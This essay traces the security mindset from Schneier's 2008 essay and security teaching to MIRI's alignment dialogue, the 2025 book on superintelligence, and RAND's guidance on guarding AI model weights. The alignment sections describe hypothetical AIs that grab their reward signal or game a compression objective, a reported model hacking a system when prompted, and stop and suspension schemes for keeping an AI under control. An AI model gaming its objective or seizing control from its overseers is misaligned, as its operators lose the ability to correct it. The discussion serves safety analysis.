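# The "security mindset" in AI alignment and the practice of information security

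## Where the phrase "security mindset" comes from

The security mindset is the habit of looking at a device, program or procedure and asking how someone could make it fail. The phrase comes from computer security, and the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known account of it in a March 2008 magazine essay. Writers on AI alignment later borrowed it. They think the designers of a very capable AI should examine its design the way a good security professional examines a lock, because the AI may search for ways around their intentions.

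Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for leaving no visible dirt and therefore sweeps the dirt under the rug, alignment has failed even though every part of the robot works. Information security protects computer systems and data from people who would read, change or destroy them without permission. For example, a hospital has to keep patients' records from thieves and from its own curious staff. Security people call someone who attempts such unauthorized access or damage an adversary, such as a dismissed employee who tries his old password. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can use. For example, a web shop might show you another customer's invoice if you change one digit in the page's address.

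A threat model describes what one is protecting, from whom, and what those attackers can do. The threat model for a bicycle lock might include a thief with bolt cutters and two minutes to spare, but leave out a thief with a power saw and a van. Software developers can draw one up before they have written much code. According to *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024), this helps them find the risks in a design early, whereas many industries still fix security flaws only after an incident forces them to, when the losses may already have happened.

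### Schneier's essay

Schneier (2008) opens *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* with a story about an ant farm. He and a friend had once opened the box and found no ants, only a card on which the buyer writes an address for the company to mail them to. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down.

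Schneier's second example was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner. The owner paints it on his valuables so that the mark can later prove they are his. When Schneier first read about it, he thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The mark reliably shows whose bottle the liquid came from, but it proves ownership only if people paint only their own belongings, which the product cannot enforce. The ant company similarly relied on customers to write down their own addresses.

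Schneier used these cases to contrast engineers with security people. Good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, as an attacker or a criminal would. They need not exploit the weaknesses they find, but he wrote that someone who never thinks this way will miss most security problems. He blamed this blind spot for the poor security of voting machines, payment cards, medical devices and internet protocols, whose designers were too busy getting them to work.

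Schneier also made the much wider claim that if more people had the security mindset, identity theft would fall, the power grid would be safer, and hospital staff would not have looked up Britney Spears's medical records, because they would have realised that they would be caught. The last example has little to do with making a system fail, and here the term means something close to ordinary prudence. Schneier offered no evidence for these claims, and they matter less to what followed than his contrast with engineers.

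Several of his readers rejected that contrast. When he reprinted the essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *The Security Mindset*, a commenter called Fred P replied that good engineering already requires thinking about failures, including intentional ones, and how to cope with them. Others brought up Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, whose thesis, in one commenter's summary, is that engineering is about foreseeing failures. Another gave the example of two expensive castings held together by a bolt. A lazy engineer picks the strongest bolt of the right size, but a better one may pick a bolt that will snap before the corner of a casting does.

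Pat Cahalan, also in the comments, offered probably the best correction to Schneier's point. He wrote that engineers do study failure, but mostly unintelligent failure, such as a sideways load greater than the building can bear, a flood that softens the soil, or lightning on a power line. Security professionals study failure that an intelligent party causes on purpose by gaming the system. He added, as enthusiasts for the mindset tend not to, that natural accidents are often orders of magnitude more likely than malice, so in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer.

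The difference is clearest with small faults. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to the essay on his blog Freedom to Tinker, and McGee's Musings' *designing with harmless failures in mind* (2008) reprinted part of his response. Felten wrote about "harmless failures", oddities in a system that do no damage by themselves. He said that not all of them lead to serious trouble, but that a clever adversary can surprisingly often combine several into something dangerous. He therefore considered them bad hygiene, to be eliminated where possible. An engineer who only has to worry about chance may reasonably ignore three unlikely faults that do harm only in combination, but an adversary may be deliberately trying to produce that combination.

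A commenter on the blog asked Schneier what he would say to people who saw a deep similarity between the security mindset and the criminal mindset. Schneier agreed there was one, and said the difference was whether a person who saw a weakness used that knowledge to make things more secure or to profit.

### A course that set out to teach it

CSE 484, an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, prompted the essay. Its professor, Tadayoshi Kohno, was trying to teach students the mindset. Schneier had often wondered how much of it was innate. He guessed that teaching someone cryptography, safecracking or document forgery is far easier than teaching them to see the world this way, and the course interested him because Kohno was attempting the harder task.

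The phrase was in use at the University of Washington before Schneier's essay made it widely known. *Security Reviews* (2007), an overview page for an earlier course there, lists the security mindset among the most important things for students to take away. It also says the subject needs teaching because insecurity is easy to miss. Developers and users can see directly whether a program does its job and how fast it runs, but an insecure program may look and behave just like a secure one until somebody attacks it.

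Kohno's students already had some background, since the course page, University of Washington's *CSE 484* (2008), required earlier courses and a good understanding of data structures and algorithms. The course used repetition to make thinking about security a habit. Every student had to post one thoughtful story or comment on the course blog each week. According to the instructions in UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog's *Example Security Review #4*, the primary goal was for students to think about security constantly, whenever they read the news or heard of a new product. For the longer security reviews, students picked an object, identified its assets (the things worth protecting), the threats to them and the possible weaknesses, and then evaluated the risks. Schneier listed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dormitory rooms among their subjects.

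The review Schneier discussed at most length was about a car dealership. A student had collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Schneier wrote that most customers would be pleased by the convenience, but someone with the security mindset would immediately wonder whether a stranger could take any car by knowing its owner's last name. The student then considered how a thief might exploit this weakness and whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax. Schneier had questions about that analysis, such as who would be liable and whether insurance would cover the loss, but he regarded these as matters of domain expertise. He thought it was more important that she had noticed the weakness and then questioned it.

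Kohno kept teaching the course, and the security mindset stayed in it. University of Washington (2009) lecture slides present it as a "new" way to think about systems, alongside threat models, assets, risks and adversaries, and list lab exercises in which students attack software, websites and networks. University of Washington's *CSE 484 / CSE M 584* (2019) page still lists the mindset first among the topics, which suggests that the teachers thought it worth the time. The course pages contain no measurement of whether students acquired the mindset from the course.

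### Percival's objection

Colin Percival, a programmer trained as a mathematician, disagreed the day after the essay appeared. In *Security is Mathematics*, a post on his site Daemonology, he argued that the habit of questioning hidden assumptions is not unique to security professionals, and that university mathematics departments have successfully taught it for centuries.

His evidence was a course called Introduction to Analysis, which he took in 1995 at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Students in the course must prove what earlier courses let them assume. The average mark on the first mid-term exam was 29 per cent, and three of about forty students scored above 50. The exam consisted entirely of proofs, and a proof that misses a single case is wrong. A student who worked out what a limit must be without first proving that it exists had not proved anything. Neither had a student who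 assumed that a continuous function must be differentiable, since some are not.

Percival also gave an example from his own doctoral work. To bound the error of a randomised algorithm, he needed to know that the range from *x* to *x*(1 + 2/log *x*) contains enough primes when *x* is large. The density of primes near *x* is about 1/log *x* and the range has length 2*x*/log *x*, so it should contain about 2*x*/(log *x*)² primes. He wrote that most computer scientists would have assumed that primes "behave randomly" and moved on. He spent a page proving that the range contains at least half the expected number, because he did not want his result to depend on an assumption nobody had checked.

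Percival argued that bugs people run into every day do not last long, so the ones that cause security problems occur under unusual conditions, such as an exceptionally large input, a corrupted file, or a network connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment. People who write proofs have learnt to look for these cases. When Percival writes security-critical code, he thinks through how he would prove it correct, without writing the proof down, to make himself consider each of them. He granted that a proof is no guarantee, but in his experience the errors it misses are mostly typing mistakes, which a little testing catches.

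This argument is good on code but weaker on teaching. Schneier said that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, which Percival misreports as a claim that it cannot be taught. An exam average of 29 per cent is hardly evidence against what Schneier said. Percival also reports that people describe the analysis course as the one that decides who will get a mathematics degree. If so, the course may select students who already think this way and send the others elsewhere, so a department full of careful provers is not evidence that the department trained them.

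Cahalan raised a different doubt in the comments on Schneier's blog. He wrote that most real security systems, unlike most mathematical systems, are not closed. He recalled Schneier's anecdote about a conference where somebody described a side-channel attack, which recovers the secret from by-products of the computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, instead of attacking the cipher itself. Schneier's first reaction was "But that's cheating", and then he saw the point. A proof that the cipher is sound would still be valid after such an attack, but the attacker would have the key. Mathematics trains people to check every case within a stated problem, whereas the hard part with SmartWater was seeing that the person applying it belonged in the problem at all.

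### What security professionals report

For fifteen years the discussion relied largely on anecdotes of this kind. In *The security mindset*, a paper in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) noted that employers were trying to hire for the mindset and that initiatives existed to cultivate it, although the term had no common definition. They interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset, based on a minimal description drawn from earlier writing, and then sorted the responses into themes.

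The researchers found three connected activities in the professionals' accounts: monitoring, investigating and evaluating. Monitoring is staying alert for anything that looks out of place. Investigating is digging into an anomaly to find out whether a security flaw lies behind it. Evaluating is judging how much the flaw matters in its larger context. In the dealership story, the student monitored when it struck her as odd that a surname was enough, investigated when she worked out how a thief could use this, and evaluated when she asked whether the dealership had reason to care. Schneier had counted most of evaluating as domain expertise rather than part of the mindset, but the professionals described it as part of the mindset.

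Schoenmakers and colleagues also found that the three develop in different ways and have different consequences, so the old question of whether the mindset is innate or teachable may have no single answer. The participants mostly spoke well of it, but they also said it put pressure on their mental health, caused tension at work and harmed personal relationships. Earlier writing on the subject had not mentioned these drawbacks.

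All 21 people in the sample believed that they had the mindset. The study can therefore describe how they see themselves, but it cannot show that they find more flaws than colleagues who would not use the phrase, or that the habit is rare outside the profession. Some evidence suggests that it is not so rare. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange*, an analysis of what software developers write about fraudulent messages and websites on two question-and-answer sites, reports the same readiness to question assumptions and think like an adversary, although developers who choose to discuss phishing are also a selected group.

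### A way of thinking and a job

The phrase reached AI alignment through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security professional credits the term to Schneier and then draws her own distinction between two parts of the mindset. The *Security Mindset* entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the alignment discussion takes place, defines the term as a predisposition to think about the world in a security-oriented way, always on the lookout for exploits, and then gives Schneier's ant farm example.

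A way of thinking about a design spread by this route. One person can practise it alone, on a product she has never touched, and she succeeds when she sees a failure that the designers missed. Defending an organisation is a different job. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current and former chief information security officers, the executives who set and carry out an organisation's security strategy. These officers are responsible for systems that mostly exist already, have a limited budget to protect them, and cannot fix everything that a suspicious person could find. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a reading list for students, starts from the premise that perfect security does not exist and that security is therefore about analysing risk. It then raises the question of how threat modelling can make use of a mindset that borders on paranoia and finds the strangest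 dangers everywhere.

The dealership example shows the gap between the two. The student needed one visit to spot the weakness. The manager would have to decide whether to ask every customer for identification, who would train the attendants, how much longer the evening queue could get, and whether the checks would cost more than losing one car every few years. He might agree with her and still leave the procedure as it is.

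## What alignment writers mean by security mindset

The dealership manager decides whether to keep his procedure based on how likely he thinks a thief is to try a surname. In the November 2017 MIRI dialogue that introduced Schneier's phrase to alignment, Yudkowsky wanted designs that stay safe even if such an estimate is wrong. The speakers are Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a security professional. Amber raises an intelligent outsider's objections, and Coral usually speaks for Yudkowsky.

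### Why search matters more than malice

Amber begins by doubting that security needs to be a subject of its own. Programmers already have to stop their systems from crashing, and she cannot see why keeping intruders out should be so much harder. Coral replies with a calculation about a program that takes in one kilobyte per session. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended, these inputs far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe but make up only 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of all possible inputs.

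If a billion random inputs had arrived every second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, the program would have received about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. Given the share of inputs that are bad, the expected number of bad ones among them is 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴. Random testing would never reveal the fault, yet someone who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

A commenter on Felten's original blog post, Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, had described a more everyday version. Some document formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The program may never check whether the same string occurs inside the attachment, because that is so unlikely (one in 2¹⁹², by the commenter's estimate). But if the program makes its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone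 who knows these can predict the likely strings and put them into a file on purpose, which may raise the odds to one in a hundred.

Amber concludes that the problem is an adversary who may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but that the adversary matters less than the optimisation. Optimisation pressure is any search that selects for particular outcomes and so finds rare states that chance would not. Even a clever attacker can't exploit a system that has no bad states, but if there are any, a strong enough search may reach them in ways the designer failed to imagine. A burglar searches like this, and so might an AI looking for the highest-scoring way to do its job, without meaning anyone harm. The analogy between security and alignment depends on this step, which the AI researcher Quintin Pope later attacked by denying that the training process is an adversary.

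Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site for mathematics and alignment, uses logic to distinguish security from bridge building. Bridge builders need a design that stands up ("there exists a design"), while security designers need one that defeats every attack their opponents can think of ("there exists a design such that for all attacks"). The second kind of statement is harder to establish. The page offers this only as a metaphor, which is sensible because a bridge also has to stand in every wind that will blow on it, although attackers search for weaknesses and wind does not. The comparison also explains why success in security is hard to recognise, because a system that has survived every attack so far may fall to the next one.

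The LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset*, credited to him and other editors, lists its last update as 4 August 2017, so the main ideas were in place some months before the dialogue.

### Three ways to protect a password file

Coral divides the security mindset into two parts. The first, ordinary paranoia, means imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them. Amber suggests calling the second, harder part deep security. It means removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on, so that being wrong about them does no harm. Coral explains the difference using a file of usernames and passwords.

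A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines someone reading the password file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. If that seems too weak, he encrypts it. Coral objects that the computer has to decrypt the file whenever it checks a password, so the key must also be on the machine, where a thief can try to steal it. Amber thinks this is still an improvement, because the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. Amber feels that this would be silly but can't say why.

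A thief who has obtained the encrypted file and one of the seven keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, bypassing the code that hides them, so the other six keys will hardly delay him. If he has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given key, his chance of finding all seven stays close to one in ten, whereas it would be one in ten million if the chances were independent. More keys may even help him, because each hiding place needs its own special code, and any of that code may contain the bug that exposes the disk. If each of seven pieces of code had a 2 per cent chance of containing such a bug, the chance of at least one would be about 13 per cent.

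Coral's answer is to store only a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash function turns a password into a string of characters, and it is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who reads the file gets strings that the login page will not accept as passwords, so the defense does not depend on showing that the file is well hidden.

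A thief could still hash a long list of common passwords in advance and look for matches. The usual remedy is a salt, a random string that the computer stores next to each hash. In Arbital's example, the password is "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL", so the computer hashes "Q4bLrainbow", which is not on the thief's list.

Coral accepts defence in depth. She would still protect the file, in case the hash function has a secret flaw. But she wants one main defence that should hold by itself, with others behind it, provided that the extra layers do not make the system harder to understand. She imagines an amateur who applies twenty home-made ciphers in a row, believing they cannot all be breakable, and says that an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. The Arbital page gives the historical example of the German Enigma cipher machine, whose makers added a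 "reflector" that sent every letter back through the wheels a second time. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which codebreakers exploited.

### The safety story

Coral thinks the main merit of hashing is that it shortens the reasoning about the system. In her view, a system's security rests on a safety story, which consists of the reasoning for why the system is safe and the assumptions behind it. She advises finding the weak points by writing the story down and asking whether you believe each assumption.

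Amber proposes "the login system works to keep out attackers", and Coral objects that this states Amber's hope instead of facts that would make the hope reasonable. "Nobody can guess the password" and "the password is too hard to guess" have the same fault. They eventually arrive at two statements that somebody could check: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities, so a trillion guesses would find it about once in 1,100 cases.

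Coral then breaks the trillion down further. The system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, and 2.6 million times 300,000 is roughly 780 billion, which is under a trillion.

Coral's story still has a gap. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's dialogue, a former security consultant noted that a thief who has stolen the password database can test guesses on his own computers, where the one-second limit does not apply. The consultant considered any password below 45 bits compromised in that case, and thought anyone below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. Coral's 50 bits are in the uncomfortable range, so her story relies on nobody copying the file. She had wanted to avoid that assumption, but hashing only weakened it. Still, the gap is easy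 to see only because her story includes numbers, which supports her method.

The consultant also complained that on most websites the user still sends her password to the server every time she logs in, so a leak from the server's memory or a fake login page will expose it however well the site hashes its password file. Coral also mentions the danger to passwords in memory. The consultant sketched a better scheme, in which the browser and the server each prove to the other that they know a secret without sending it. A dishonest administrator could have used the stored secrets to impersonate users, so the consultant revised the scheme to use public-key cryptography. The consultant concluded that cryptographers had solved the problem but hardly anyone used the solution.

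The Arbital page has the most elaborate example of a flawed safety argument. A builder writes a small program that demands a password before doing something dangerous. He proves mathematically that it can reply only "Yep" or "Nope" and never says "Yep" to a wrong password. He also inspects the chip's transistors under a microscope and locks the machine in a fortress with twelve keys. Even so, a cryptographer tells him that the password will probably be easy to extract.

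The program compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker tries each possible first character many times, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the next position. The builder's password has 20 characters, each of which can be any of the 95 printable ones. Someone guessing blindly faces about 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities, but an attacker who times the replies needs at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays. The builder's proof was correct about what the program replied, but it did not cover how long the reply took. To fix this, he has to make the program take the same time to reject every wrong guess.

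Coral is unsure whether writing out safety stories teaches anyone deep security. She calls the advice "screwy" and says she is "wildly guessing" that it may help.

### Harmless failures

Yudkowsky's clearest real-life example comes from Felten's "harmless failures". Companies that sent automatic emails and did not want replies often used a made-up sender's address, such as donotreply@donotreply.com. Then somebody registered the domain donotreply.com and began to receive everything sent there. According to Princeton CITP's post, this included messages that had bounced because the recipient's address was wrong, some with the original text attached. Among them were bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq.

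Felten saw two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what might arrive at that address and realised that some of it was dangerous, or they could have decided that no good could come of the failure, even though it looked harmless. He wrote that "the first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you". Yudkowsky took this sentence as a description of deep security. Someone with ordinary paranoia asks how likely anyone is to register the domain, then turns to more urgent problems. Coral would notice that she had been assuming those emails went nowhere and would try to make the assumption unnecessary, for example by leaving the original text out of bounced messages.

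Felten supposed that the companies knew they did not own the domain and judged the failure harmless. One of his commenters thought it more likely that they expected people not to reply when told not to. Coral calls such people "happy innocents", who picture how a system will work and never ask how it might fail. If the commenter was right, ordinary paranoia would have been enough to prevent the mistake. Another commenter was surprised at how few people knew of RFC 2606, which reserves certain domain names so that nobody can register them. If the companies had used one of those names in the sender's address, no stranger could have bought the domain.

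Yudkowsky's other example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. By his account, they treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to steal anything with it. A crash means the code has done something its developers believed it could not do, so they no longer know what else it might do. The Arbital page describes a similar attitude at NASA. If engineers there found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it, however unlikely that was to happen during the mission.

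NASA's engineers are strict because a probe is expensive and has to work the first time, even though they have no attacker to worry about. The Arbital page acknowledges that a company making an ordinary word processor might reasonably wait for a customer to complain. This part of the mindset therefore depends on how serious a failure would be and whether one can try again, and it would apply to some AI systems even if the comparison with burglars turned out to be bad.

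### The transfer to AI

Halfway through the dialogue, Yudkowsky steps out of the fiction to describe a conversation about an AI that improves itself. He had been discussing how to measure its progress, so that it would not do too much unsupervised thinking if a breakthrough came overnight. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The designers should have the system measure its own improvement. Once this exceeds a set amount, whether after a month or a millisecond, the system should suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened.

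New abilities should work the same way. An operator with a stop button has to be awake, understand what he sees and press the button in time. If the system may use only methods that he has already approved, a slow response from him delays the work without making it less safe.

This removes an assumption about speed but adds the assumptions that the measurement is right and that the suspension works. Yudkowsky admits that some other mistake may keep the system from working as intended, but he prefers that problem to a system that does harm while working as designed. The comparison with hashing makes the proposal look better than it is, because a stolen hash file no longer contains the passwords, while a suspended AI still contains whatever worried its designers.

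His more ambitious rule is that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. If its designers expect the search to come up empty because they have blocked every harmful result they could think of, they are back to hiding keys. The Arbital page illustrates this with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general agent that chooses whatever actions maximise a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and so train it to do what they wanted. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking the signal away from them. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximise reward. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* later defined hacking in much the same way, as following a system's rules while subverting their intent.

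In another case, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. But according to the Arbital page, the AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The streams look random until the AI sees the key, and then compress to almost nothing. The page's editors suspect that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for a result he would have disliked.

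They derive the "Omni Test" from such cases. They consider a design wrong if the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything, even if the actual system is too weak to do harm. They think the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and that a bunker full of explosives should come second at best. They acknowledge that this has no strong counterpart in computer security, because a bank cannot redesign its burglars the way developers can redesign an AI.

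But they would need to know how. Coral could recommend hashing because cryptographers had already worked out hash functions, whereas Yudkowsky has nothing comparable for an AI's wants. When he tries to write a safety story for one, he says only that training will reach only settings with certain "properties P", and that no settings with those properties would lead the AI to work out how to kill its programmers. He does not say what the properties are, and he concedes that the statement still relies too much on hope.

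An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page, who describes the disagreement with MIRI as mild, writes that some approaches to controlling AI have plainly fatal defects, such as making the system a hundred times as expensive to run, while others look troubling mainly through the security mindset. Because time spent on one kind of defect is not available for the other, the commenter argues, anyone who wants the exotic failures fixed first has to show that they are more likely or easier to fix. The commenter would look for workable approaches first and become stricter later, and guesses that this would also have been the right course in the early days of cryptography. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that an approach with a hidden flaw is not workable, but that would not settle which defects to work on first.

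### One skill or two

Yudkowsky says that the division between ordinary paranoia and the rest of the mindset is his own. In his dialogue, a critic named Amber objects that the examples look like more and less clever ideas of the same sort. Another character, Coral, answers that real categories are often fuzzy, and that the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative.

This is too quick, because Coral has already drawn conclusions that depend on a difference in kind. She tells Amber that many people, possibly including Amber, will be unable to think in the deeper way, and that someone who sees the trick with the ants should not assume she would also see what was wrong with donotreply.com. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies this to projects and their leaders. His evidence for the claim is mostly his experience with other skills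 and a guess about what the people who wrote various password rules were thinking.

A reader on LessWrong who had recently taken a computer security course found this unconvincing. The reader thought that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum, and reported that the course marks had one peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. One set of exam marks is weak evidence, particularly if the exam tested knowledge of known flaws. The reader's list of what the course taught is stronger evidence against Coral's view. It included "default deny", the rule that a system should refuse anything not explicitly allowed, which also summarizes Yudkowsky's proposal for AI abilities. Building on simplicity is equally standard advice. *Reliability, Security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on a security textbook, reproduces the book's recommendation to keep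 designs as simple as possible so that people can judge their reliability and security.

Coral tells ordinary paranoids to learn the deeper ideas that others have already found. She thinks the ability to come up with new ones is rare. That may well be true, but it is also true of most fields, and it does not require a second way of thinking.

Schneier's essay, from which Yudkowsky took the phrase, mainly supports the easier half, ordinary paranoia. Schneier told readers to ask how they would evade a security device, and then how they could protect themselves against such attacks. Coral defines ordinary paranoia in almost exactly this way, and she uses the ant farm and SmartWater to illustrate how inventive an ordinary paranoid can be. Schneier also wrote that anyone can practise the mindset.

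Percival, on Daemonology, read more into Schneier's examples, taking the ant farm as a case of a hidden assumption. But noticing an assumption is only the beginning of deep security, and Schneier does not suggest a way of selling ant farms that would make the buyer's honesty irrelevant. Felten goes beyond noticing assumptions when he advises people not to rely too much on their own cleverness. Coral is therefore right that security professionals already teach deep security, although Schneier's essay is a poor place to look for it.

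Coral accepts "security mindset" as meaning ordinary paranoia plus deep security, but for much of the dialogue she contrasts it with ordinary paranoia, as if it meant only deep security. Two people who agree that an AI laboratory needs the security mindset may therefore want quite different things. One may want more people to attack the system, while the other wants a design that would survive even if all those people missed something.

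### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if somebody built it with anything like present methods. The chapter on the engineering problem is called "A Cursed Problem", and the *Resources for Chapter 10* on the book's website discusses how much we can learn from historical comparisons.

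In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler picks out the book's comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors. He reports that the book names several "curses" that have ruined such projects. For example, nobody can fully test a Mars lander before it reaches Mars. According to the book, the same gap exists between an AI that is too weak to kill everyone and one that is strong enough. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weak one, but the ideas have to work on the strong one at the first attempt. The book also discusses hacking as something an AI does. The blogger cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, mentions a passage on page 51 about OpenAI's model o1, which hacked a computer system after being prompted to do so.

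The argument in Adler's account does not need the comparison with computer security. It is closer to NASA's reason for fixing unlikely crashes than to Coral's contest with a thief, both of which were already on the Arbital page in 2017. But Adler reasons as Coral does when he considers the reply that engineers might get more than one attempt if they could detect a failed alignment early and switch the system off. He writes that the scheme for detecting the failure and switching the system off would then have to work the first time. Coral made the same objection to encrypting the password file, which leaves the programmer with a key to hide. Adler is less certain than Coral, and suspects that such a scheme could add some safety, though he would not want to bet on it with so much at stake.

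## What defending a real organisation involves

Adler doubted that a scheme for catching a misaligned AI would work on the first attempt. A company's security staff expect some of their defences to fail, and much of their work is limiting the damage and cleaning up afterwards.

When an AI company finishes training a model, it has a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense. He needs little more than the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and he can use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

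### Guarding one file

The security team begins by finding out how many copies of the weights file exist, because a single forgotten copy can defeat otherwise thorough security. A researcher may have made a copy for an experiment, and an engineer may have left another on a test machine. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including taking a less secure copy.

The team also lists who might want the file and what they could do to get it. The 38 methods range from guessing passwords to bribery, wiretaps and an armed break-in, and some are cheap. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Even loyal employees can be a risk, because a spy can pose as somebody else and fit his story to what they already believe. If an employee thinks AI should advance more slowly, for example, the spy can invite her to join a scheme that supposedly slows it down.

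Next, the team restricts access. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access her job requires, so an engineer who only needs to send questions to the model can't read the file itself. RAND recommends that even people who work directly with the weights do so through software that makes copying difficult, and that the most sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without drastically cutting that number, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

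Outsiders may also have access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of AI companies, describes a reported breach in April 2026 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. An unauthorised group reportedly reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a third-party contractor's access. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a company that lists only its own employees as having access will miss this route.

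The team then has to keep the software up to date. A patch is an update that repairs a known flaw, and once it is released, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND reports that the patch had been available for more than two years. A hasty update can break a program, but the flaw remains open to attack while the team tests the patch.

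Some attackers will get in anyway, so the team keeps logs of who opened, copied or moved the file, and checks them for anything odd. Weights can take up terabytes, and that much data is harder to move unnoticed than a page of passwords. The team can also set out honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake weights file with a tempting name. Even so, RAND reports that most of the best-resourced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them.

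When an alarm goes off, somebody has to decide whether to shut the system down, and security may then conflict with reliability. A reliable system keeps working when something breaks, but a secure system has to keep attackers out even if that means it stops working for everyone else. For example, if the power goes out, an electric lock on a server room door can fail open, which lets people escape from a fire, or fail closed, which keeps out a thief who cut the power. Many buildings avoid this dilemma with a door that always opens from the inside, but software does not always have such an easy compromise. If the logging system crashes, the model can either go on answering customers without a record or stop until somebody repairs the log. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI fails closed because it suspends itself until a programmer has checked it, while an AI that keeps running until an operator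 presses a button fails open. If a company's system fails closed, every false alarm interrupts service to its paying customers.

The last task is recovery. In 2014 an attacker took over the administrative tools of Code Spaces, a company that stored other people's program code, and deleted its data and backups within hours. The company went out of business. A backup out of the attacker's reach might have saved it, but no backup can undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief still has a copy. The team can change the passwords and keys, work out how the thief got in, and warn people he might use the model to harm.

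### Five levels of attacker

How much security a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure | Independent layers of security |
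|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of access to the weights | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers | No number given |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Four |
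| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights | Eight |

At SL2, RAND recommends that managers promote a "security mindset". This is one item in a long list, next to strict rules for remote work.

A company can use the levels to decide which attack methods to ignore. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond any attacker less capable than the state-backed groups, so a company worried only about criminals has little reason to spend money defending against them. But it cannot make up for a gap in one defence by spending more on another. For example, even the best encryption will not stop a bribed employee who has permission to decrypt the file.

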